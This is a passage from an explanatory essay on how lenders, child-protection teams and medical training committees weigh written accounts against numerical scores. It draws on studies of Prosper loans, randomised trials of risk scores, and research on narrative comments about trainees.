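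The lenders made these mistakes and still did well overall because most of the useful information was in the financial data. A lender who reads missed payments correctly but is a little too impressed by a claim of success will still rank most borrowers well. Her mistakes about stories matter more when the financial data distinguish borrowers less clearly, as was the case among borrowers with poor credit in both large studies.

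The lenders could not yet have known how often people who wrote "reinvest" repaid, because Prosper opened in 2006 and no three-year loan had reached its end by October 2008. The text-mining model was trained on thousands of completed loans, so its advantage came partly from hindsight. That advantage does not show that a computer analysing the same stories in 2007 would have done better than the lenders.

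### Loans that nobody made

Lenders funded about 9% of the requests in the data used by Iyer and colleagues, and under 2% of those in the lowest grade. Nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have repaid.

Because repayment is observed only for funded loans, a phrase can look like a better sign than it is. Suppose lenders were wary of anyone who wrote "explain why" and funded such borrowers only when the rest of the application looked excellent. The funded borrowers who used the phrase would then repay fairly well, and the phrase would look harmless even if it was a bad sign among applicants in general. The lenders' caution may therefore look like an overreaction partly because it screened out the riskier borrowers who used the phrase. Controlling for financial data helps only if those data capture whatever reassured the lenders.

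Selection can also exaggerate how much lenders knew. Iyer and colleagues could check this for the hidden credit score because they had scores for unfunded requests too. From funded loans alone, they would have estimated that lenders inferred 39% of the difference in hidden scores within a grade. Including unfunded requests lowered the estimate to 33%. They see no reason why selection should favour the interest rate over the credit score when both are tested on the same loans, but they could not test this for default.

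The text-mining model recommended funding about 21,600 of the requests that lenders had rejected. Only lending to a random sample of those applicants would have shown whether the recommendations were right.

### Sixty lenders and one loan

The median funded loan had 115 bidders and 60 lenders. Having so many people judge each loan may explain much of the contrast with hiring, where experts usually predicted less accurately than a formula, largely because they applied their own weights inconsistently.

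Pooling many lenders' judgements reduces that fault. Suppose a single lender's judgements correlate 0.7 with the formula that imitates her, and the rest is random error that other lenders do not share. If 60 such lenders use the same weights, the average of their judgements would correlate about 0.99 with that formula. Prosper's auction set rates from many bids, though not by simple averaging, so they should also be steadier than one person's guess.

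Pooling lenders' judgements does not remove errors they share. If most lenders are impressed by claims of success, 60 of them will be as wrong as one. An auction can make shared optimism worse, because the most trusting lenders offer the lowest rates, and the lowest rates win. The area under the curve would not show this, since it measures only whether lenders ranked borrowers correctly, and they could do that while charging everyone too little.

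Iyer and colleagues did not measure how well individual lenders predicted default, so the accuracy of the interest rate is weak evidence of how well a single loan officer reading a single letter would do so. Prosper later replaced the auction with rates based on its own risk rating, which left lenders able only to accept or decline those rates.

### Borrowers with a reason to mislead

Borrowers write their stories to get money, which makes these stories different from the randomly chosen product reviews in the memory experiments. *Predicting Repayment Success in IT-Mediated Peer-to-Peer Lending* (2012), a workshop paper on 1,099 loans from another platform, describes the incentives. Within any credit grade, the riskiest borrowers gain most from seeming safe. They risk little by misleading a lender, because they never meet her and she would struggle to prove in court that a hopeful description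 was a lie. On that platform, borrowers who used more emotional and less complex language were more likely to default, but this result held only for texts longer than 48 words.

Rewarding a claim can make it less informative. If at first only good borrowers describe themselves as successful, and lenders reward them for it, risky borrowers have a reason to copy the claim. Once both groups make it equally often, its likelihood ratio is one. Herzenstein and colleagues found something like this pattern. Lenders rewarded claims of success, which did not predict repayment, while claims of hardship and morality predicted repayment but brought no extra money. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the study covered only six kinds of claim and "trustworthy" was a partial exception.

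Netzer and colleagues consider whether their findings would still hold once borrowers knew about them. They say this would become a problem only if the findings were widely known and borrowers had both a reason and the ability to change how they write. Borrowers clearly have a reason, but Netzer and colleagues doubt that they have the ability, because people choose pronouns and tenses largely without thinking.

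That argument was reasonable for loans from 2007 and 2008, when borrowers had to find their own words. A language model can now turn anyone's desperate plea into a calm paragraph about monthly budgets. If good and bad borrowers all use one, style should lose most of its value as evidence. Facts that a lender can check would keep their value, and what a borrower chooses to tell the model might still be revealing. But a lender who kept using the old word weights could do worse than one who ignored the text, because the borrowers with the most to hide would have the most reason to have it rewritten. The lender would need new repayment records to learn which words still predict default, and for three-year loans those take up to three years to collect.

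## Child protection teams: callers' accounts beside a risk score

Prosper's lenders saw each borrower's story and financial data together, so nobody knows how they would have judged the stories without the numbers. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that made this comparison for calls about children at risk. Staff at a county child protection agency in Colorado always had the caller's account and the family's file, but could see a risk score for only about half of the families, chosen at random.

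### A call, a file and a score

American child protection agencies learn about most children through a hotline. Many callers are teachers, police officers or doctors, who must by law report suspected abuse. In this county, teams of social workers, usually four to six people, met each weekday morning to review the latest calls. They read out the caller's account, looked up the family's history and talked for about 20 minutes. They then had to decide unanimously whether to send an investigator, and they sent one for about 30% of children. In one case, police had arrested a caregiver for drink-driving after an accident with an unrestrained child in the car, and the team sent an investigator.

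The score came from a statistical model fitted to about 500,000 records from across the state. It rated, from 1 to 20, how likely the agency was to remove a child from home within two years. The predicted chance of removal was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The model's area under the curve was 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Most of the model's predictive power came from the household's past contact with child protection. The present allegation was not an input, so the score did not reflect what the caller had just reported.

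Workers could already look up nearly everything that went into the score, so someone who could absorb a whole file perfectly would have learned little from it. But one call can involve several children and adults, each with a history, and *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Benavides-Prado and colleagues) notes that workers find it difficult to use all that history systematically.

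The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals. Families who were reported again kept their original assignment. Teams did not have to consult the score, but they recorded it in 73% of the cases where it was available.

### Fewer hospital visits from the same number of investigations

Grimon and Mills had no direct measure of accuracy, because nobody knows what would have happened to each child under the opposite decision. Instead, they used statewide hospital records to count visits starting 30 days after the call. If teams send investigators to the children who most need them, fewer children should later come to harm.

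The main measure is a harm index that gives equal weight to six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children investigated | about 30% | none detected | not significant |
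| Hospital visits for injuries, per child | 0.166 | −0.034 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Harm index, in standard deviations | 0 | −0.050 | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% on the harm index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points | 0.004 |
| Children with any hospital visit | 41% | −0.5 percentage points | not significant |

Grimon and Mills report a 29% fall in injury visits, or about six fewer per hundred children, in their abstract and introduction, but a 21% fall, or between three and four fewer, in their results table and conclusion. Only the lower figure matches the estimates in the table. The standard error there implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%.

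The result for the harm index is somewhat firmer, but Grimon and Mills had not decided in advance how to combine the six kinds of visit, and other ways of combining them gave p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. The drop in extreme harm, the most striking result, amounts to about 20 children and comes from an analysis they had not preregistered. Neither the number of children removed from home nor the number of new reports changed detectably, although the trial was too small to rule out even large effects on removals.

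A coding error in the trial also overwrote some families' group assignments, so Grimon and Mills left out 238 children. Another 80 children moved from the group without scores to the group with them. On the least favourable assumption about those 80, the effect on the harm index shrinks slightly, to −0.041, with a p-value of 0.10. Overall, the trial is fairly good evidence that the score helped, though its evidence on the size of the effect is weak.

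### Whether teams chose better

Children may have come to less harm because teams chose the right families to investigate or because investigators did better work. Investigators did not normally see the score, which makes the second explanation less likely. Grimon and Mills tested the first explanation by looking at the children whom teams decided not to investigate.

Random assignment made the two groups of families equally risky on average before any decision, so if uninvestigated children later came to less harm in one group, the teams in that group must have been better at recognising who was safe. The harm index for uninvestigated children was 0.060 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, a difference that was not quite significant at the usual 5% level. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had seen the score, compared with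 6% when they had not, a statistically significant difference.

Teams achieved this without investigating more children with high scores or fewer with low ones. At each score, the investigation rate was almost the same whether or not teams could see the score.

The law explains part of this. The agency had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child had no history and a score of 1. It could not investigate a family with a long history if the latest call did not describe abuse or neglect. The teams' choices still improved, so they must have become better at telling apart children with similar scores.

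### Averaging the evidence or dividing the work

When teams saw the risk score, the investigation rate did not rise for high-scoring children and fall for low-scoring ones. Both changes would be expected if teams averaged the score with their rating of how alarming the call sounded.

Grimon and Mills infer instead that, because the score had already summarised the family's history, teams could focus more on what was new in the call and what it meant for this particular family.

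An invented example shows why that can be better than averaging. Two callers each report a different father for drinking heavily while looking after his children. Both families have the same score, and their histories each imply a 10% chance of serious harm, or odds of 1 to 9. The first family's history consists of four earlier reports about the same drinking, all of which the agency has investigated. The second family's earlier reports were about something else, and the father moved in last month.

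The first call mostly repeats what the agency already knew, so its likelihood ratio, given the history, might be 1.2, which raises the chance of harm only to about 12%. The second call describes a new danger, and if its ratio is 4, the chance rises to 31%. If the two calls are equally alarming and the families have the same risk score, a team that averages the story with the score would treat both families alike.

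The team still has to read the file to tell families apart, but with the score it no longer has to work out how serious a family's whole history is. It is also less likely to count old problems again because a new caller mentions them.

The evidence for this explanation comes from notes that teams typed during their discussions. Grimon and Mills counted words about family structure, such as "sibling" and "custody", and words about time, such as "new", "current" and "prior". With the score available, the share of notes mentioning family structure rose by 4.1 percentage points from 59% (p = 0.059), and the share mentioning time rose by 4.3 points from 65% (p = 0.039).

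These small changes fit the explanation but do not establish it. The list of time words includes "past", "previous" and an abbreviation for "history", so teams that merely talked more about the past would have produced the same result. The tool also listed a separate score for each child, and a note about which sibling had which score could have been counted as attention to family structure.

Nearly all of the reduction in harm occurred among the referrals whose notes showed some sign of uncertainty, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", which were about half of the total. This may be because a summary of the file helps most when a case is hard to follow. But the children in these cases also came to more harm without the score, so there was more harm to prevent.

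Another possibility is that the particular number hardly mattered and that seeing any score reminded teams to think about the family's history. Grimon and Mills say they cannot rule this out.

### Following the score alone

Grimon and Mills also asked whether the agency would have done better to investigate the highest-scoring 30% of children and ignore the calls. They could not test this on real families because the law requires investigations that the score would not recommend, so they estimated the result from the families whose teams had no score.

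| | The rule would investigate | The rule would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **The team investigated** | Outcome known | Assume the child would have been no worse off without the investigation |
| **The team did not investigate** | Try a range of benefits from an investigation | Outcome known |

The assumption in the top right cell, that none of the investigations the rule would cancel had done any good, favours the rule. Even so, teams with the score did slightly better than the rule unless an investigation lowers a child's harm index by more than one standard deviation. That would be a very large benefit, about twice the gap in harm between children who went into foster care and those who did not. But the difference between the teams and the rule could be due to chance, so it does not establish that the teams were better.

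The trial's result also does not contradict the finding that formulas usually match or beat experts. In that research, the experts and the formulas generally had similar information, whereas the rule in this trial used no information from the call. A fairer comparison would use a formula that included a few coded facts from the allegation, such as the type of injury and who reported it, but the trial did not test such a formula.

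### The contribution of the calls

The trial randomised whether teams saw the risk score, and every team heard the caller's account. The results therefore show that adding a score improved judgements based on accounts and files, but they do not measure how much the accounts contributed. Measuring that would require another group of teams that had the file and the score but did not hear the call. An agency could not responsibly do this with live cases, though it could try it with closed ones.

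Some of the results suggest that teams knew something useful beyond the score. Among children with the top score of 20 whom teams decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score. It was only about 0.1 above average when they could, although the p-value for the improvement was 0.07. These children all had the same score, so the teams must have used other information to recognise which of them were relatively safe. That information included police records, custody arrangements and details in the file, as well as the call.

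Earlier research at another hotline supports the same conclusion. A technical fault there made the tool display some wrong scores, and workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, evidently because they had noticed something in the case that did not fit it.

### Disparities between groups

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score narrowed gaps in harm between groups of children, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls had higher average harm than other children when teams worked without the score, and the estimated gaps were 55% to 82% smaller when teams had it. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported strong evidence from a joint test that the four gaps had changed, but that result came from a software problem they have since corrected.

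Grimon and Mills have slightly stronger evidence about who gets investigated. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool were about 43 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than other children. With the tool, that gap almost disappeared. Seeing a low score may have led teams to reconsider calls that sounded alarming partly because of the family's race. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and when Grimon and Mills used the full 20-point scale, as they had planned before the trial, the reduction in the gap was no longer statistically significant.

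Following the score alone would have created other gaps. It would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated without the tool, and it is unclear whether this would have prevented more harm among them.

### Social workers who explained the score away

Researchers rarely hear the conversations in which people combine a story with a number. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, elsewhere in Colorado. The meetings covered 207 referrals, and a random subset of the teams could see a similar risk score.

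When the score matched the team's view, workers acknowledged it and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned it. Workers found scores in the middle of the scale useless, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score was much higher or lower than they expected, they usually explained why they thought it was wrong. One worker guessed 8 before seeing the score, learned that it was 15, and said, "I'm gonna stick with 8."

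Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided against investigating a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker reconsidered the child's cuts, which might or might not have come from scratching. In the other, the team had planned no new investigation of an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, a worker alerted the colleagues handling that case and proposed merging the new allegation with it.

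The workers had some good reasons to disagree with the score. They often pointed out, correctly, that it left out the current report. A child's fresh injury is like the broken leg missing from a formula, and a team should act on it even if the family has no history. Workers also knew which families were already receiving help and which callers were going through a bitter divorce.

But they applied this criticism selectively, even though the score leaves out the call whether or not it agrees with the team. If a team closes a case and then sees a score of 1, the low score may reflect only a lack of history, so it offers less reassurance than the team might think. Some workers also attributed high scores to parents' criminal records, which the model did not use.

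Ignoring mid-range scores is easier to defend, because the predicted chance of removal changes only moderately across that range. But the scale is easy to misread, because going from 15 to 20 multiplies the odds of removal by nearly six at the predicted rates in the trial by Grimon and Mills. In both counties the screen also showed the percentages, but teams discussed only the 20-point score.

Eiermann and colleagues see this habit of discounting scores as one reason such tools often have modest effects. The decision to investigate had no clear relation to the score in either Douglas County or the county that Grimon and Mills studied. Grimon and Mills's trial still found fewer injuries, so a score may be useful even when decisions have no clear relation to it. We cannot tell from the transcripts whether the Douglas County teams were right to discount the scores, because Eiermann and colleagues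 did not follow the children afterwards.

The timing of the score may matter too. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams heard the call, looked at the score and then deliberated. In Douglas County, teams made an initial decision before looking at the score. Seeing the score early can shape which questions a team asks, but a team that has already made a decision may see the score as a verdict on its work. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the counties differed in other ways. The Douglas County tool was new, and many workers there did not know what went into it, while workers in the trial county had helped to design theirs.

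### Other trials and hotlines

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), in *Algorithms and Decision-making*, report on the larger randomised trial in Douglas County from which the transcripts came. Teams with the score investigated slightly more high-risk cases but did not close fewer low-risk ones. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers worry more about missing an abused child than about visiting a family unnecessarily. The trial assigned the score to teams on particular days, so a family first assessed without a score might get one if somebody reported the family again, which makes it harder to trace the score's effect on children over time.

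Supervisors in Northampton County followed the score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 4,752 referrals that gave them a score alongside the usual case records. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and more foster-care placements, with little change for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Later reports are a weaker measure of safety than hospital visits, because a child who has moved to foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the first report.

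Experience also seems to affect how people use a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that the decisions of less experienced hotline workers matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers, who were far more likely to order an investigation at the same score. The senior workers may have understood the calls better or been more cautious, and agreement with the scores does not show which group was more accurate.

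### Biased records and removal as a target

Critics object that these tools learn from biased records. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines a risk assessment from Washington that more than 30 states adopted, and argues that algorithms built on such assessments have reinforced biased ideas about which families are dangerous. A score based on past contact with the agency could be biased in a similar way. If teachers and neighbours report poor families more readily, those families build up longer histories and get higher scores. If high scores then lead to more investigations, the histories get even longer.

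The Colorado model excluded race and ethnicity, but a family's history can still reflect how people treated the family because of its race or ethnicity. Following the score alone would have led to an estimated increase in investigations of Hispanic and low-income children, which gives the critics some support. The teams in the trial largely avoided the feedback loop because they did not investigate more families with high scores. High scores did lead to more placements in Northampton County, but Baron and colleagues found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

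Removal from home is a flawed outcome to predict because it is the agency's own decision. A model that predicted it perfectly would also predict the agency's mistakes, and would give low scores to children whose abuse the agency tends to overlook.

Hospital records provide a partial check, because the model's developers did not have them. Children with higher scores later had more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment, and this held across racial, ethnic and income groups. Children who went into foster care during the trial also had a harm index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Removal from home is therefore a usable stand-in for harm, though hospital records omit abuse or neglect that never brings a child to a doctor.

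A team could not tell from even a perfect prediction of harm where an investigation would do the most good. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. A team that knows an investigator visited a family last month may have good reason not to send another, even if the family's score is 20, unless the caller describes something new.

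## Medical training committees: written comments beside numerical ratings

The people who decide whether a trainee doctor may progress have often worked with the trainee, whereas child protection teams knew most families only from a call and a file. The same supervisors supply both the numerical ratings and the written comments.

A clinical competency committee makes the decision. This group of senior doctors reviews each trainee several times a year. *Reframing Validity* notes that training programmes in the United States and every specialty programme in Canada must have such a committee, and that British programmes use similar panels.

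### From the ward to the meeting

Curtis, Kassam and colleagues (2023), in *Competence committees decision-making; an interplay of data, group orientation, and intangible impressions*, followed two committees at one Canadian institution. Supervisors there watch a resident (a qualified doctor training in a specialty) carry out a task, score it from 1 to 5 and add a comment. A 4 or 5 means the resident is competent at that task. Many programmes also use in-training evaluation reports, in which supervisors give a set of ratings and can comment at the end of each clinical placement.

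Before the meeting, one member reviews the resident's scores, comments and exam results. That member then summarises the file for the others and proposes a status, such as "progressing as expected". The committee adopts the proposal unless somebody raises a concern, in which case the members discuss it before deciding. Across 28 decisions, the committees spent just under seven minutes on each resident.

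### Ranking residents from comments alone

Sherbino's *Assessment Literature (from the last 12 months) that every CE should read* summarises a 2013 study by Ginsburg, Eva and Regehr of 903 in-training reports on 63 internal medicine residents. Scores from the first two years had a correlation of about 0.4 with third-year scores and about 0.6 with a ranking of the residents in their third year. The written comments also contained plenty of information about who was doing well, but adding them to the scores did not improve the predictions.

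In a follow-up, *The Hidden Value of Narrative Comments for Assessment*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and Eva (2017) looked at how consistently people read the comments. They removed the scores from reports on 94 first-year residents at the University of Toronto and gave the comments to 24 internists from outside the programme, who had no training in the task. In about 45 minutes, each internist read a year of comments on 15 or 16 residents, sorted the residents into four categories from outstanding to unsafe, and then ranked them.

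The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in rankings that came from differences between residents and not from disagreement between readers. For a single reader it was 0.60 in one year's intake and 0.73 in the other. Averaging several readers raises it, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one reader's reliability is *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* readers is

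$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With *r* at 0.60, four readers should reach a reliability of 0.86. The four readers in the study reached 0.85, and in the other intake they reached 0.91.

Junior doctors can do this too. In *Cracking the code* (2017), twelve second-year residents ranked 48 first-year residents from written comments about them. The combined rankings of four second-years had a reliability of 0.84, and the second-years' rankings correlated 0.90 with those of senior doctors.

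These figures are much higher than the reliability of the scores, which was only about 0.5 over nine placements in the 2013 study, but the scores faced a harder test. The readers all judged the same comments, whereas the reliability of the scores depends on whether different supervisors, on different placements, rated a resident similarly. High agreement between readers is good evidence that comments have a meaning doctors can recognise, but it doesn't establish that the supervisors who wrote them were right.

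### Finding struggling residents early

In the 2017 study, Ginsburg and colleagues also asked internists to rank residents from their first three reports of the year. A single reader's reliability was still 0.66 and 0.60 in the two intakes, and they calculate that two readers would raise this to 0.80 and 0.75. They suggest a programme could have two doctors read the comments early in the year to find residents who need help.

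That would be quick, since reading three reports on each of 15 or 16 residents took only 15 to 20 minutes. But the researchers did not test whether it finds anyone sooner than the scores would. Rankings from the first three sets of comments correlated 0.66 and 0.63 with rankings from the full year. For scores, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.63, so early scores predicted the year's scores at least as well as early comments predicted the year's comments. Both sets of correlations are inflated because the full year includes the first three reports.

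### Why high scores say little

Scores can still be weak evidence about a particular resident, because nearly everyone gets high ones. One cause, according to members of the Canadian committees, is that residents usually choose when to ask for an assessment, and many waited until a supervisor had praised them. One member recalled that nobody had any low scores for the first few years. The same member worried more about residents with only fours and fives, who might be avoiding difficult cases.

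Supervisors also hold back criticism. For *Failure to Fail*, Dudek, Marks and Regehr interviewed 21 clinical supervisors in Ottawa about why supervisors often pass trainees whose work they have judged unsatisfactory. Doctors in other studies mention discomfort, lack of time and the permanence of written records as reasons for holding back.

As an invented example, suppose competent residents get a 4 or 5 on 95% of their assessments and struggling residents do so on 85%. A high score is then only 1.12 times as likely for a competent resident, so it barely helps to tell the two groups apart. A low score is more useful because it is three times as likely for a struggling resident, but even struggling residents rarely get one. Averages over many assessments can still separate the two groups, which may be why the scores in the 2013 study predicted later performance fairly well.

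Comments give a cautious supervisor more room to hedge than ratings do. Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues, in *Hedging to save face*, explain the vague and indirect wording of comments with politeness theory, which holds that people avoid literal language to spare one another embarrassment. Experienced readers allow for this. Ginsburg, Regehr and colleagues (2015), in *Reading between the lines*, interviewed 24 senior doctors who had sorted residents using written comments about them. The doctors looked for warning flags and inferred what the writer had meant. They also considered how specific the comments were, how many there were and whether the comments agreed with one another.

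The categories in the 2017 ranking study illustrate the code. The top one was "outstanding, excellent, exemplary", and "solid" and "safe" belonged to the second. A committee member may read "solid" as faint praise, even though a patient might be pleased to hear it said of her doctor.

A code in written comments is useful only if both the writer and the reader know it. A supervisor who calls every good resident "solid" will unintentionally harm some of them. Comments are also subject to the inflation that affects scores. Anderson, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms*, note that both grades and comments tend to be positive.

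### How members weigh comments against scores

According to *What/Why/When/Where/How Framework and Faculty Development Workshop*, a training guide for people who write these comments, American committees value comments from end-of-placement forms more than any other source. Observations of members at work complicate this claim.

Ryan, Teunissen and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Their Minds*, asked 22 committee members at seven American medical schools to think aloud as they reviewed 55 real student cases. Members typically started with a summary page of averages and graphs, often with a comparison to classmates, and formed a first impression from it. They then looked for trends and read the comments, especially when something did not fit. Conflicting evidence rarely changed the first impression. Members tended to explain an odd result as a bad day, or to discount it if they did not know the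 supervisor who had reported it.

When a score and a comment disagreed, committee members tried to work out what the supervisor had meant. One member saw a score of 2 out of 4 beside a comment she considered good, and wondered whether the supervisor had understood the scale. That is a reasonable question, but a member who asks it only when the score contradicts her own impression will keep that impression whatever the evidence. The Douglas County social workers did much the same when they explained away surprising risk scores.

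In the Canadian meetings, comments mattered most for prompting discussion. Members used them to check whether a score was believable, and a single worrying comment could dominate a review. One member recalled a long discussion of a trainee whose progress "all looked fine, except for one comment", and feared that the committee would give that comment too much weight. The committees discussed only five of the 28 cases in depth. Once they noted a concern about a trainee, it tended to follow that person for a year or two.

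Committee members seem to form a first impression from the numbers and use the comments to decide which cases to look at again. Neither study shows whether members gave the comments the right weight, because neither checked the decisions against how the trainees later performed. Comparing committees does not settle this either. *Reframing Validity* describes one Canadian committee that checked every item in each file and another that worked from the chair's summaries, and they reached similar results. But both found that most trainees were progressing well, and when few trainees are struggling, two committees can agree on nearly everyone and still disagree about those few.

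### Comments about men and women

*Gender and Inconsistent Evaluations*, a study of emergency medicine residents, found a difference between men and women in their written comments but almost no difference in their scores. Between the first and third years, average scores rose from 2.3 to 3.0 for men and from 2.3 to 2.9 for women. Men's comments also improved, from an average of three negative and seven mixed comments in the first year to one negative and three mixed in the third, while positive comments rose from 25 to 27. Women started with more positive comments than men, but received fewer positive comments in their third year than in their first.

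A committee that relied on the comments could therefore conclude that women had stopped improving even though their scores showed continued improvement. Without an independent measure of performance, we cannot be sure that the comments, rather than the scores, were biased. Supervisors might have given women generous scores and expressed their doubts in the comments. But a reader who trusts the comments more because scores are inflated would be assuming that this happened.

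### Language models that read comments

A large programme produces more comments than a committee can read closely, so researchers have tried using software to analyse them. Most of this work tests whether a program can describe a comment as a human reader would. In a 2025 study from Taiwan, *Automated Evaluation of Reflection and Feedback Quality in Workplace-Based Assessments*, two experts rated the quality of written feedback in a random sample of 300 assessments. BERT, a language model far smaller than those behind current chatbots, then sorted supervisors' feedback into high and low quality with 92% accuracy.

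*Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, a 2025 review, describes a model that judged the quality of feedback to surgical trainees with 83% accuracy but only 37% sensitivity, which means it missed nearly two thirds of the comments it was meant to find. *The Role of Natural Language Processing in Graduate Medical Education*, another review, describes an experiment in which Booth and colleagues trained several language models to sort 10,218 comments by the skill they concerned. None did better than an older, simpler program.

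The quality of a comment is also separate from the quality of the doctor. "Misses abnormal potassium results when the ward is busy" is excellent feedback about a resident whose performance is worrying. A program that recognises good feedback could help a committee identify which files contain too little feedback to support a decision, or which supervisors need training. A program that ranked the residents themselves would have to learn the hidden code in comments from past readers, and would probably learn their biases too.

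### What only one member knows

Committee members bring their own memories of trainees to the meeting as unwritten narrative evidence. The American accreditation council accepts that this informal knowledge can help, while Canada's Royal College wants committees to rely only on what supervisors documented beforehand.

Tam, Wadhwa and colleagues (2020), in *The role of previously undocumented data in the assessment of medical trainees*, observed a Canadian committee that allowed members to share undocumented knowledge of trainees, and interviewed its seven members. One member said that a trainee could get "intense" when colleagues did not follow his instructions. Another had noticed something similar and described a patient for whom the trainee had resisted a less aggressive treatment. They concluded that he was uncomfortable with uncertainty, which gave his supervisors something to work on.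 They would not have reached that conclusion from the written record or one member's memory alone.

But groups often fail to combine what their members know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, divided information about candidates in an imaginary election among the members of each group, then had the groups choose between the candidates. In a simplified version, all three members of a group know the same three good things about candidate B. Each also knows two good things about candidate A, one that everybody knows and one that nobody else does. Every member sees B ahead by three to two, but together they know four good things about A, so A is the better choice.

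When every member had all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. When the information was divided among members, groups tended to choose the candidate who had been most popular before they talked. Stasser and Titus argue that discussion favours facts that everyone already has and facts that support what members already think.

Part of the reason is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 20% chance of mentioning it. On a committee of seven, a fact that everyone knows has a 79% chance (1 − 0.8⁷) of being mentioned at least once, compared with 20% for a fact that only one member knows.

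Later experiments have repeated the pattern. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about what all three members knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. Committees of colleagues may have an advantage when members hold different information. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers were best at identifying a suspect when everyone had all the clues, while groups that included people who knew one another did better when each member had different clues.

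The committee that Tam and colleagues observed could also lose such information because it left out of its final report anything that other members had not experienced or did not agree with. When one member complained that a trainee's letters were too long, others said they had found them fine, and the committee dropped the point. That was sensible, because the others had read the trainee's letters too. But if only one member has seen a trainee handle an emergency at night and she reports a problem, the others' failure to report it is no evidence against her account. A rule that requires agreement would still discard it.

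When members speak up, the committee can also count the same evidence twice. Of the 22 members whom Ryan and colleagues interviewed, 20 also supervised students. If a member wrote a critical comment in March and describes the same incident to the committee in June, the others may take it as confirmation of the written comment.

### Ratings and patients

Studies of written comments mostly test whether the comments agree with scores or whether different readers agree about them. Hatala, Sawatsky and colleagues (2017), in *Using In-Training Evaluation Report (ITER) Qualitative Comments to Assess Medical Students*, reviewed 22 studies and found that comments generally agreed with scores and other measures of performance. They found little evidence about the decisions people base on comments. Agreement with scores is a poor test of what comments add, since comments that matched the scores perfectly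 would add nothing. When the two disagree, researchers need a later outcome to tell which was right.

Several researchers have followed doctors into practice, but they tested the training programmes' final ratings, not the comments. In American programmes, committees consider both scores and comments before rating residents on a set of skills called milestones. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, linked the ratings of 6,898 new hospital doctors to 455,120 hospital stays by older patients.

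| Comparison | Difference in deaths within 7 days | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High against low overall milestone rating | 2.7% more | 5.2% fewer to 10.6% more |
| Top against bottom quarter on the certification exam | 8.0% fewer | 13.0% to 3.1% fewer |

About 3.5% of patients died within a week, so the difference associated with exam scores is roughly three deaths per thousand stays. Patients of doctors with high exam scores were also 9.3% less likely to return to hospital within seven days. Milestone ratings were not associated with any outcome, though the interval is wide enough to allow a modest benefit. One possible reason is that every doctor takes the same exam, while committees apply different standards. Ryan and colleagues found that one committee member might expect 70% on a test where another expected 75%.

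Results in other specialties are mixed. Smith, Yamazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings*, found that surgeons' ratings near the end of training were associated with their patients' complication rates early in practice. Kendrick and colleagues had earlier found no such link among general surgeons. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* reports that ratings of professionalism and communication were associated with how patients later rated their doctors' behaviour. A supervisor who has watched a resident talk to patients for months has much better evidence about that behaviour than a written exam provides. But the researchers had only the final ratings, so they could not tell how much the supervisors' comments and scores each contributed.

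## Procedures for combining accounts with numbers

Members of medical training committees tended to form an early impression of a trainee and then explain away whatever did not fit it. Several procedures are meant to prevent this or limit its effects. Researchers have tested some against later outcomes, but others are supported mostly by argument and by evidence from job interviews.

### Rating the parts before judging the whole

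Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose the mediating assessments protocol, a method for choices such as whether to buy a company. They modelled it on the structured interview.

The decision-makers first list a handful of qualities that matter, such as the strength of the managers at the company they may buy. Analysts then rate each quality separately, using only the evidence about that quality and ignoring how important it is to the decision. At the meeting, board members take the qualities one at a time and decide, first individually and then together, whether to accept each rating. They discuss the purchase as a whole only after every rating is on display, and then they vote. The protocol also allows for broken-leg exceptions, since a deal-breaker such as accounting fraud ends the process at once.

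Kahneman said in an interview reported by the NZ Herald that the purpose is "basically to delay intuition". According to *The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, an extract from a later book by Kahneman and others, the main objective is to reduce noise, meaning random differences between judgements that should agree.

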